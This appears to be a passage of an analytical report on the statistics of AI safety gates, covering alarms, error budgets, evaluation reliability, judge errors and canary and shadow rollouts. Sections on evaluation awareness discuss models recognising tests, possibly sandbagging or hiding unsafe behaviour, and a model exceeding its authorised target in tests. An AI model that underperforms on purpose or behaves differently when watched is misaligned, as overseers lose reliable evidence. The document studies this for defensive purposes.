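Suppose users hold 10 million conversations a month with the chatbot, and the company tolerates one serious breach of its safety rules per 100,000 conversations. The budget is then 100 breaches a month, equivalent to a target of 99.999% of conversations without a serious breach. Google warns that no alarm can protect such a target from a total failure, even if it triggers an automatic response directly, because the budget would run out in 26 seconds. Trying a change on 1% of users first would extend that to 43 minutes. But an unsafe chatbot rarely fails in every conversation, so the alarms mostly have to catch smaller increases in the breach rate.

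At the tolerated rate, the company should expect 100/720 breaches an hour, or about 0.14. A burn rate of 14.4 means two breaches in an hour. If breaches occur independently, the number $k$ in an hour follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unconnected events:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{k}}{k!}, \qquad \lambda = 0.139.$$

In a given hour, the chance of no breach is 87.0%, the chance of exactly one is 12.1%, and the chance of two or more is 0.88%. Over a 720-hour month, a chatbot that breaches exactly as often as the company agreed to tolerate would therefore reach the alarm's limit about 6.3 times by chance alone. This calculation treats each clock hour separately. An alarm that continuously checks the last 60 minutes also catches a breach at 2:50 followed by another at 3:10, which raises the monthly figure to about 12.

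Google's rules fire only above the threshold, so two breaches in an hour of exactly average traffic would not quite trigger them. Two breaches are enough if traffic is slightly below average, and one is enough if it is below half the average. If most of the chatbot's users are asleep at three in the morning, software acting on this alarm would halt the chatbot over one bad answer. Adding Google's shorter window does not prevent this, because a single breach in five minutes of average traffic already produces a burn rate of 86.

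Longer windows do help, as these figures for average traffic show. They count an alarm as soon as breaches reach the limit:

| Window and burn rate | Breaches needed | Breaches expected at the tolerated rate | False alarms a month, separate windows | False alarms a month, rolling window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour at 14.4 | 2 | 0.14 | 6.3 | 12 |
| 6 hours at 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 day at 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
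| 3 days at 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 13 |

The three-day alarm is unreliable because its limit equals the tolerated error rate, so an acceptable chatbot reaches it about half the time. Google uses it only to open tickets, and it would be a poor trigger for a halt.

An alarm with a longer window takes only a little longer to detect a real problem. If a new version breaches the rules ten times as often as the company tolerates, the rolling one-hour alarm goes off after about 1.7 hours on average and the six-hour alarm after about 3.6. If one such version comes along every three months, only about 3% of the one-hour alarms are real, and with $H$ at $200,000 and $C$ at $20,000, halting on one of them is never worthwhile. For the six-hour alarm, $p$ is about 28% and the break-even wait is 1.4 hours, so it could justify an automatic halt at night.

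Google has the same difficulty with services that have few users. At ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target, one failed request uses about 14% of the month's budget. One of Google's suggestions is to pool related services. The chatbot's company could count serious breaches together with milder ones, such as insults, and tolerate 10,000 a month, or about 14 an hour. An alarm at a burn rate of 3 would need 42 in an hour, which would almost never happen by chance. But if serious breaches rose tenfold, from 100 a month to 1,000, the total would rise by only 9% and the alarm would not go off. Google likewise warns that the complete failure of one small service may not register in the pool.

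Another suggestion is to generate artificial traffic. The company could replay known attacks against the live version every hour, which would produce plenty of data without harming anyone. Google cautions that artificial requests cover only a small part of what users do, and that successful artificial requests can hide failures that only real users encounter. The company should therefore count artificial and real requests separately.

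Like Wald's test, the Poisson figures assume independence. When a new trick spreads on a forum, breaches come in clusters, and the alarm should catch these. But one determined user can also produce a cluster, so the company might do better to count users than conversations. Labelling errors could also far outnumber real breaches. A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand would produce 10,000 false reports a month, against a budget of 100. People would have to confirm each report before it counted against the budget, which would bring back the delay of human review.

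### Which harms can have a budget

A safety budget can borrow the arithmetic of a reliability budget, but it has to drop the idea that a company may use up whatever failures remain. Otherwise, a budget of 100 serious breaches could be read as permission to commit them. Reliability engineers do treat budgets this way. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) tells product teams that they may use the budget as they like, provided they don't exceed it. It also describes Chubby, an internal Google service that failed so rarely that other teams built products that could not work without it. If Chubby gets through a quarter without falling below its target, Google deliberately switches it off for a while. No company could defend giving out a few harmful answers because the month had gone well.

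The usual reply is that a target of zero does not prevent harm either. Suppose the chatbot breached its rules only once in a million conversations, a tenth of the rate the company tolerates. With 10 million conversations a month, it would still be almost certain to miss a target of zero in any given month. It could breach the rules only once in about 195 million conversations to have a 95% chance of meeting the target. A company with such a target would either keep halting its service or stop taking the target seriously. People do choose impossible targets. In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, 12% of those who used reliability targets set their strictest one at 100%. It is plausible that they then ignore these targets, but the 12% figure is not evidence that they do.

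This reply is convincing for harms that are fairly common, limited in scale and possible to put right. The budget determines only when to act against a whole version, and the company can still investigate every breach and help the people it affected. The reply fails for harms that are unacceptable even once.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, argues that error budgets worked well for simple web services but that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, now call for "error budgets of zero". This is a notable concession from Google engineers, since Sloss coined the term site reliability engineering (SRE). They recommend looking for hazard states, conditions in which bad luck is enough to cause a loss. A system can be in such a state for weeks before anything goes wrong, which leaves time to act.

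They illustrate this with a Google program that automatically reduces the computing capacity reserved for services that use less than their share. In 2021 the program received figures that greatly understated a critical service's usage and, working as designed, scheduled a cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody knew a cut was pending, and it caused a major outage when it took effect.

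For an AI company, hazard states might include a crashed monitor, a product launched without its safety classifier, or an agent that can move money without approval. A company can realistically aim for zero hazard states, though not for zero harmful answers. Software can often check for these states without judging content, and can halt the system before anyone is harmed.

For harms in between, a company can weight breaches by severity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes this with "failure budgets" that also vary by type of use. But under a single weighted total, fewer breaches of one kind leave room for more of another. Suppose that an insult counts for 1 point, detailed help with a violent crime counts for 50, and the monthly budget is 100. A chatbot that insults nobody can then help with two violent crimes and stay within its budget. Separate budgets for each kind of harm prevent this.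 The gravest harms should have no budget, so that one confirmed case is enough to trigger a halt.

An overall rate also doesn't show who is harmed, since all 100 breaches could involve children. Google suggests separate targets for different groups, and in one of its examples the target is 99.99% for paying customers and 99.9% for everyone else. That is a normal commercial choice for reliability, but a company would struggle to justify giving safer answers to people who pay. A lower tolerated rate for children and people in crisis would make more sense.

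Customer satisfaction is not a reliable guide to the right safety target either. Google advises loosening a service's target if the service misses it but customers remain happy. That advice doesn't carry over to safety, because a user who asks a chatbot how to hurt someone is satisfied when it gives clear instructions.

### How many organisations use error budgets

Surveys of software professionals give very different figures for the use of reliability targets and error budgets, partly because their questions differ. In McCoy and Forsgren's report of April 2020, 46% of the 572 people surveyed used reliability targets, and more than half of those users rarely or never reviewed them. The survey left out error budgets because not all teams use them. Catchpoint, which sells monitoring software, found in its *2021 SRE Report* (2021) that only 20% of almost 300 respondents made heavy use of error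 budgets. DevOps Institute's *Global SRE Pulse 2022* (2022) combined targets and error budgets in one question. Of its more than 460 respondents, 12% used them everywhere, 24% in several teams, 44% in some teams and 20% not at all.

Nobl9's *SLOs Providing Improved Operational Efficiency, Visibility, and Business Benefits* (2023) reported that 69% of companies used targets. Nobl9 sells software for managing targets, and all 314 participants worked on monitoring at organisations with at least 500 employees. In the newest survey, Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), 24% said their team actively used targets or error budgets to detect or limit drops in performance. Catchpoint collected 418 responses in July and August 2025. These surveys mostly reached people who already work on reliability or take an interest in it, so use across the software industry is probably lower.

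These figures don't measure how often an empty budget leads to a freeze. In the 2020 survey, 90% of those with targets took some action after missing one, but the most common answer was an internal measure, which could be almost anything. About 30% of Catchpoint's respondents in 2021 said they worked to avoid triggering the consequences of missed targets, which may mean that many of the others faced no consequences. The clearest example of a working freeze comes from one company, Schlumberger, which supplies technology to the oil industry. It told McCoy and Forsgren that it stops new features for 30 days when a service uses up its budget or comes close.

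Error budgets are also harder to enforce for AI because its reliability is hard to measure. In Catchpoint's 2025 survey, only 13% of respondents were highly confident that they could monitor the reliability of AI components, and 46% had little or no confidence.

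## How far a failed safety evaluation can be trusted

Break-even waits and error budgets both depend on a count of harmful answers, and that count can be wrong. The company may have run too few trials, or the model may answer differently the next time. More trials reduce both kinds of chance error, but they don't correct errors caused by a labelling program that keeps making the same mistake or a model that has seen the test before.

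### How many trials a gate needs

Suppose the chatbot's company sends a new version 200 attack prompts and gets two harmful answers. The measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A clean result leaves doubt too. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ harmless answers in a row is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

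$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 200 clean trials, the true breach rate could still be 1.5%. The company would need about 300,000 clean conversations to show that the chatbot commits no more than one serious breach per 100,000. Those conversations would also have to resemble ordinary ones, which most safety tests deliberately do not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its difficult test conversations do not represent average traffic. A failed test of this kind therefore gives little idea of $H$, the harm per hour.

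A gate's limit has to allow for chance. If the company tolerates harmful answers to 1% of attack prompts, these are the results of three possible rules:

| Harmful answers that trigger a halt | Chance of halting a version at 1% | Chance of halting a version at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 200 | 32% | 94% |
| 6 in 200 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 18 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 99% |

Halting at three in 200, the lowest count above 1%, stops a third of acceptable versions. Halting at six in 200 avoids this but misses almost half of the versions that are three times as harmful as allowed. Only the larger test keeps both kinds of error low.

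Companies also test for many harms at once. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly fails a safe system 5% of the time, the system fails at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Lowering each check's false-alarm rate to 0.25% reduces that probability to about 5%, but the checks then miss more unsafe systems. The company could also rerun any failed check on fresh prompts and halt only after a second failure. This takes minutes and also reduces the probability to about 5%, but it removes only failures due to chance.

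### Variation between runs

In Larsen's experiment with repeated harmful requests, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label across all 20 runs for 92.5% of requests. Among the five runs at each temperature, a single run matched the most common label for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, and ten or more for deployment decisions.

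Repeated runs are a good idea, but a gate should use the share of harmful answers across all runs rather than the most common label. A request that gets a harmful answer in four runs out of 20 counts as safe by majority, yet a user who keeps asking will soon get that answer. Among requests that ever drew full compliance, the median expected number of attempts needed to get it was two. The share of harmful answers is also steadier than the verdict on any one request, because some of the changes between runs cancel out.

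The labelling model was also inconsistent. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero gave exactly the same answer in all five runs, but for nine of those requests the labelling model gave the identical answers different labels.

### Errors in the labels

If a judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, a system with a true harm rate of $r$ will have a measured rate of

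$$m = s\,r + f\,(1-r).$$

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of models that process audio, reports both kinds of error. Human annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so $s$ was about 98% and $f$ about 14%. A system with a true rate of 1% would then have a measured rate of about 15%. The company could solve the equation for $r$, but 314 safe responses only determine $f$ to within about four percentage points either way, which is far too coarse for a 1% limit. The company would need more human labels to narrow that range, because testing the chatbot more would not improve the estimate of $f$.

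Raw agreement between judges and people can hide such errors. Two judges who each label 95% of answers safe at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The judge in *SARSteer* scored 0.81. A majority of five judges did about as well in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of audio-visual models. It matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses, with a kappa of 0.82, while the human annotators scored 0.84 among themselves. Most of the disagreements were over borderline cases.

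Judges do much worse on some subjects. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 100 mental-health dialogues. They agreed on 78 to 87% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models judged answers to 56 requests about violence and similar harms and to 300 about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scores. On whether the English answers were safe, the judges' chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 for the violence group and slightly below zero for the advice group, although raw agreement on advice was 74%. They agreed most, at 0.90, on whether the model had refused a violent request. One judge called an answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because the Hindi version lacked warnings,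 although the English version had none either. Some of the judges must have been wrong where they disagreed, but the study can't identify which because it had no human labels.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the measured harm rate. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the answers under 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. With a limit of 20%, the model would have passed under three of the prompts and failed under nine. Sampling error on 400 requests is only about four percentage points either way, far less than the 24-point spread between prompts.

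The effect varied by category. The rate for copyright requests, a quarter of the set, moved by 39.6 points between wordings. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, though that is a lot for misinformation, where the average rate was 7.3%. Harassment did not move because the judge found almost nothing harmful in it. GPT-4.1's overall rate moved by only 2.1 points, and the same models ranked safest and least safe under every wording. A company can therefore get a steadier gate by leaving copyright out of it and never changing the judge or its prompt. Zhang had no human labels either, so a fixed prompt may still be consistently too strict or too lenient.

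Changing the judge has a similar effect. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% of the 35,005 answers in Larsen's experiment as full compliance, while Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3% of the same answers that way. Haiku's 8.3% included 940 answers that Llama had labelled as refusals.

Automatic judges do worst on answers produced by deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models in five ways and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them, or 78%, harmless. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.) Four other judges then labelled a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

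One of these attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps the answer most likely to count as harmful. Even a good judge will make some mistakes over that many attempts, and the attack selects them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that an attack has worked. Its results are harsher than a company should expect on ordinary traffic, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. They also can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed. But this selection closely resembles a red-team exercise, in which testers try to provoke harm and look only at what the judge flags, so someone should read the flagged answers before any system is halted.

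The company could try to cancel the judge's errors by using the same judge to compare the new version with the old one. This works if $f$ is the same for both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the model under test, so a new version that merely writes in a different style could set off the alarm.

### Leaked test items

A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, using 20 tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other test items and their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in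 one of them.

Counting every leaked item as wrong cut this model's average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is severe, since the model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. In a separate comparison, two programming agents scored 13 and 16 points lower on slightly altered versions of 89 familiar tasks.

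Safety tests can leak in the same way as these tests of ability. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared safety classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall score did 57.2 percentage points worse on the new prompts. The new prompts may have been harder, but a company that chose this classifier for its score on the public prompts would have a much weaker monitor than it expected.

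Leaked test material mostly leads to undeserved passes. Replaying known attacks against the live chatbot, as the company might do to generate data, also becomes less informative once developers have trained later versions on those attacks. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by generating half of its fixed attack prompts with an attacker model that it did not use for training.

### Models that recognise a test

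Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of commercial models, the newest model scored highest.

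This experiment measured whether models recognise a test when asked. Unprompted, a model might not consider the question, or it might behave the same either way. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that what a model thinks is being tested predicts its behaviour better than how often it mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness was measured. Models commonly recognise tests, but nobody has shown that this usually changes the result.

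The limits of a safety evaluation are clearest when a model passes. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If each model had faced only 50 cases, Sol's result would still put its true rate above a third, while Astra's true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. That range also assumes that Astra behaves in real use as it did in the test. Days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The AI news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model secretly underperformed in tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

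If models can hide unsafe behaviour during a test, a failure can become less convincing, because the check catches fewer unsafe releases but raises just as many false alarms. The earlier worked example had 90 real failures and 495 false alarms. If half of the unsafe releases that the check used to catch now behave well during the test, it catches 45 and still raises 495 false alarms, so only about 8% of failures are real. If an unsafe release does $200,000 of harm an hour, the expected harm from waiting falls to about $16,700 an hour. This is less than the $20,000 cost of an hour offline, so halting at once never pays.

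A model's awareness that it is being tested can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A person who reads the transcript can confirm that the harmful act occurred, which rules out an error by the judge. The reviewer will find it harder to determine whether the model would do the same in real use, and is unlikely to manage that in half an hour at three in the morning.

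### Failures that no evaluation detects

Some failures never produce a failed check. *Evaluation Blindness*, by the independent researcher Priyanka Bajaj, studies failures during which every measurement looks as it would in a healthy system. Bajaj collected 50 incidents, 36 of them from public records such as court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. The other 14 are composites based on anonymised business cases, which Bajaj excludes from claims about frequency. Bajaj counts an incident as silent if no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. By this definition, 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) were silent.

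The dataset is too weak to support that figure as a general rate. Even for a random sample of 36, the 95% interval would run from about 37% to 68%, and this sample isn't random. Five of the silent cases are failures of evaluation itself, which count as silent by definition. Without them the share is 14 out of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled every incident. A second annotator checked 20 cases and agreed on all of them, but that agreement covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. The list also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI in any useful sense, and a lawyer who filed a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented, a case that involved no monitor.

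Relying on public records could make silent failures look more or less common than they are. Failures that an alarm catches early seldom reach a court, so the records undercount them, but the records also omit silent failures that nobody has discovered. The dataset still shows that serious AI failures can continue without an alarm, and that this is not rare among the cases that become public.

Bajaj's severity-weighted failure budget allows 1 point per 1,000 requests for critical decisions such as credit or medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as 3 points, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as half a point. This is more lenient than it looks, because a credit system that handles 100,000 requests a month could have 33 critical failures and stay within budget. In the paper's own example, one critical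 and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests use 5% of the budget by its formula, but the example mistakenly shows 50% and a warning.

A more basic difficulty is that the budget counts only the failures that somebody notices. If half of all failures go unnoticed, the real total is twice the recorded one. The company therefore needs people to read a random sample of the answers that no monitor has flagged. By the same arithmetic as before, a reviewer who reads 300 of these and finds nothing harmful can conclude that the rate of harmful answers among all unflagged ones is probably below 1%.

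Reading single answers would still miss some harm. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that risk can build up over a long conversation, or through what a system stores in memory, while every reply looks acceptable. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, but its argument is a good reason to include whole conversations in the sample.

### Which evaluations can halt a system unattended

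How steady an evaluation has to be depends on how much it can stop. A judge that wrongly flags 14% of harmless answers might be tolerable for blocking single replies to a narrow class of dangerous requests, yet useless for withdrawing a model. For halts of a whole version or more, the evidence supports roughly this division:

| What failed | Response |
|---|---|
| A check that needs no judgement of content, such as a crashed monitor, a missing classifier or an agent acting outside its permissions | Halt automatically |
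| A large rise in clear-cut harms, such as help with violence, under a fixed judge and prompt | Halt automatically if the failure repeats on fresh prompts and the old version passes the same test |
| An overall harm rate slightly above its limit | Stop adding users and page a person |
| A test of financial advice, mental-health support or copyright | Call a person |
| A red-team attack that only an automatic judge has scored | Have a person read the answers first |
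| A test that the model may recognise as one | Call a person, and never restore a system on a pass alone |

Running the old version through the same test helps protect against a broken evaluation. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a health test 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A similar mistake in a safety test could have led software to halt a sound model. If the old version also fails after months of safe use, the test may be at fault, although a new attack could also have defeated both versions. Software can't easily distinguish a faulty test from a new attack, so it should page someone.

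OpenAI makes a similar division in its arrangements for using Astra internally. A model has to pass alignment evaluations before staff can use it, and a mistaken halt at that stage does little harm. Once the model is running, a monitor checks for misbehaviour and pages people, who can stop the work.

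## Canary rollouts and automatic rollback

A model may behave differently in a test than with real users, so companies also try new versions on a few real users at a time. Engineers call this a canary rollout, after the canaries that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. If the new version does worse than the old one, software can return everyone to the old one without waiting for an engineer.

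### How the comparison works

Google's *Canarying Releases* treats a canary as an experiment with two groups. The canary group gets the new version while the control group keeps the old one. The two run at the same time because usage changes over time even without a new release. If a company switched everyone to the new version on a Monday and compared the results with the previous weekend, it would partly be measuring the difference between weekends and working days.

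The chatbot's company should assign users to the groups at random, since volunteers for a new version are unlikely to be typical. It should also keep each user in one group instead of assigning each message separately. Google warns that an answer from the canary can change the user's next request, which the control may then handle. If conversations moved between versions halfway through, nobody could tell which version had caused a bad ending. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, recommends a control group of the same size as the canary, started at the same time. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* adds a check that each group has roughly the planned number of users, because a mismatch means the assignment is broken.

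The company has to report results for the new and old versions separately. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1% and may look like ordinary noise. Google also advises keeping an absolute limit, because a new attack that works on both versions can make both worse while the difference between them stays at zero.

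A version that passes goes to more people. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes a rollout that goes from employees to 2% of production and then to everyone. The chatbot might go from staff to 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and 100%. Each step needs its own pass rule stating how many conversations the version must handle first, how much worse than the control it may score, and which events end the rollout regardless of other scores. In Spinnaker, for example, the whole canary fails if a metric marked as critical fails.

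### An automatic rollback in Amazon SageMaker

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a service called SageMaker AI for running models. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* and a companion page on alarms describe how it replaces one model with another:

1. The company sets up alarms in CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service. Without alarms there is no automatic rollback.
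2. SageMaker starts a second set of servers, the green fleet, with the new model. The old servers, the blue fleet, keep running.
3. SageMaker sends a small share of the traffic to the green fleet and waits for a set time, called the baking period.
4. If any alarm goes off during that time, SageMaker returns all the traffic to the blue fleet.
5. If no alarm goes off, SageMaker moves the remaining traffic to the green fleet and shuts the blue fleet down.

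A company can also move the traffic all at once or in more than two steps. Nobody has to approve a rollback. However, rollback is quick only while the blue fleet is still running the old model. If a fault appears a week later, after that fleet has been shut down, someone has to deploy the old model again.

The example alarms in AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* cover failed requests and slow responses. They would not go off if a chatbot promptly gave instructions for making a poison. But SageMaker also accepts custom metrics, so a company can have a classifier score the answers and send the share of harmful ones to CloudWatch. Pan (2026), a software blogger, therefore goes too far in concluding that gradual rollouts rely on bad releases causing errors, and that this assumption fails for AI.

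It would have to change some of the example settings, though. They treat missing data as healthy, so if the classifier crashed, the alarm would not go off and the rollout would continue with the answers unchecked. Meta says its own release checks can be set to fail when no data arrives. One of the alarms also averages errors over both fleets, and AWS notes that errors from the old fleet can then end the deployment. If the new version exists to fix a safety flaw in the old one, the old version's harmful answers could stop the fix from being deployed.

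The example error alarm checks the latest two ten-minute periods. The chatbot handles 10 million conversations a month, so a 10% canary gets about 460 of them in 20 minutes. That is enough to reveal a version that fails constantly, but a version that gives two harmful answers per 10,000 conversations would usually give none in that time.

### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer in one conversation per 10,000 and the company wants to know if the new one has doubled that. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly failing a version that is no worse, and wants a 90% chance of catching one that is twice as bad. With harm rates $r_0$ and $r_1$, each group needs about

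$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\big[r_0(1-r_0) + r_1(1-r_1)\big]}{(r_1 - r_0)^2}$$

conversations. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and stand for the one-sided 5% error rate and the 90% power. With $r_0 = 0.0001$ and $r_1 = 0.0002$, $n$ is about 257,000. For harms a hundred times rarer, it is about 26 million.

| Rise in harmful answers | Conversations per group | Time with a 10% canary | Time with a 1% canary |
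|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 per 10,000 | 12,000 | 8 hours | 3.5 days |
| From 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 257,000 | 8 days | 11 weeks |
| From 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 2.6 million | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| From 1 to 2 per million | 26 million | 2 years | 21 years |

A canary is therefore good at catching versions that are much worse than the old one at something fairly common. It can't detect a modest rise in a rare harm quickly enough to be useful. Even if the company put half its users on each version, it would need five months to detect a doubling in the rate of a harm from one in a million.

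Larger control groups help only a little. If everyone outside a 1% canary counts as the control, the canary needs about 172,000 conversations instead of 257,000, but the company has to score 17 million conversations from the old version. Labelling errors matter much more. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, detecting the rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 takes about 2 million conversations per group. With a judge that wrongly flags 14%, like the one in *SARSteer*, it would take about 290 million. Having people confirm the flagged answers avoids the need for such large samples but delays the rollback.

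These figures also assume that the result is checked only once, at the end. For continuous checks, *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a sequential test at Netflix that lets software stop a canary automatically as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes how adjusting for other information that predicts the outcome shortened a test of a streaming application. This adjustment probably wouldn't help much with rare harms, because a company has little advance information that predicts which conversation will go wrong.

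A canary rollout can miss severe harms that are rare. In a week, a 10% canary handles about 233,000 conversations. If none of them contains a grave failure, the true rate could still be one in 78,000, which would mean nearly 130 grave failures a month after full release. One confirmed grave failure should therefore end the rollout, and the company also needs other evidence that the version is safe, such as tests that try to provoke the harm.

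A canary rollout can miss harms that build up over weeks, such as dependence on the chatbot, because no single answer looks harmful. Short-term reactions can even be misleading. A live comparison of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o looked favourable, but the company later had to withdraw the update.

Ordinary software also has faults that take time to appear. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that stops bad software rollouts in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Most catastrophic faults there appear within an hour of an update, but one update crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours afterwards. The program therefore makes a quick judgement from the first hour of data and a slower one from 30 days of data.

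An AI company could do something similar by leaving a small random group on the old version for a few months after everyone else has moved to the new one. If the groups diverge in measures such as hours of use at night or requests for crisis help, the company has evidence that the new version is the cause. Keeping the old version running costs money, and the group using it misses any improvements. The method also conflicts with frequent releases. A company that releases every two weeks can't finish a three-month comparison before the next version arrives, and Google advises against running several canaries at once.

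### Shadow testing

A company can collect much of the same evidence through shadow testing. It copies live requests to the new version, then scores and discards the answers, while users see only the old version's answers. Google calls this traffic teeing, and Meta uses it before updates reach production.

The nearest published equivalent for chatbots is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, from June 2026. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. It then searches the new replies for misbehaviour and estimates how often each kind will occur after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at any data from real use.

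When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* had the direction right 92% of the time, according to a post on the study. Forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. This is a good result and supports using replayed conversations in a gate, but the sizes of the changes were harder to predict. The website gmagazine puts the median error at a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors at about a factor of 10. It also says that the method's advantage over assuming the previous rate was less clear across all kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts with errors this large could justify holding back a version that seems ten times worse than the old one, but not one that seems slightly over its limit.

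Shadow testing is better than a canary for detecting rare harms, because a company can replay 26 million old conversations without harming anybody. The replay takes computing time, and people still have to check what the classifier flags. The 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study would have been too few for this, because a harm that occurs once in a million conversations would have turned up about once across all four models.

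In a replayed conversation, the user's next message responds to the old version's reply, so a replay can test the new version's replies one at a time but can't show where a long conversation with it would have led. Old conversations also contain attacks designed for the old version, and attackers start adapting to the new one only after its release.

Agents are harder still, because the shadow copy must not send a second email or place a second order. Google similarly warns that artificial traffic on a billing system could charge customers' real credit cards. A company can give the shadow agent simulated tools, but the agent may then detect the test.

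Outsiders mostly can't repeat such tests. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers, and has looked into public chat data as a substitute.

### Who goes first

The usual defence of canaries is that someone has to use a new version first, and without a canary everyone would get it at once. Stopping the rollout early also spares the users who would have come later. This defence is convincing but incomplete, because the people in the canary bear the risk for the others, usually without knowing it.

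A canary of 257,000 conversations at two harmful answers per 10,000 produces about 51 harmful answers, roughly 26 more than the same users would have received from the old version. If the harm is an insult, most people would probably accept that to find out whether the new version is worse. If it is detailed help with a violent crime, the experiment is indefensible, because the company would be waiting for dozens of cases to confirm something it should have acted on after the first. The victims of such a crime would also be people who had never used the chatbot.

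A canary is easiest to defend when the company has learned what it can from shadow tests and the remaining harms are mild or reversible. Starting with employees helps, since they know they are using an unfinished version. But employees are adults who understand the product and rarely ask it for help in a crisis, so they don't represent the public well.

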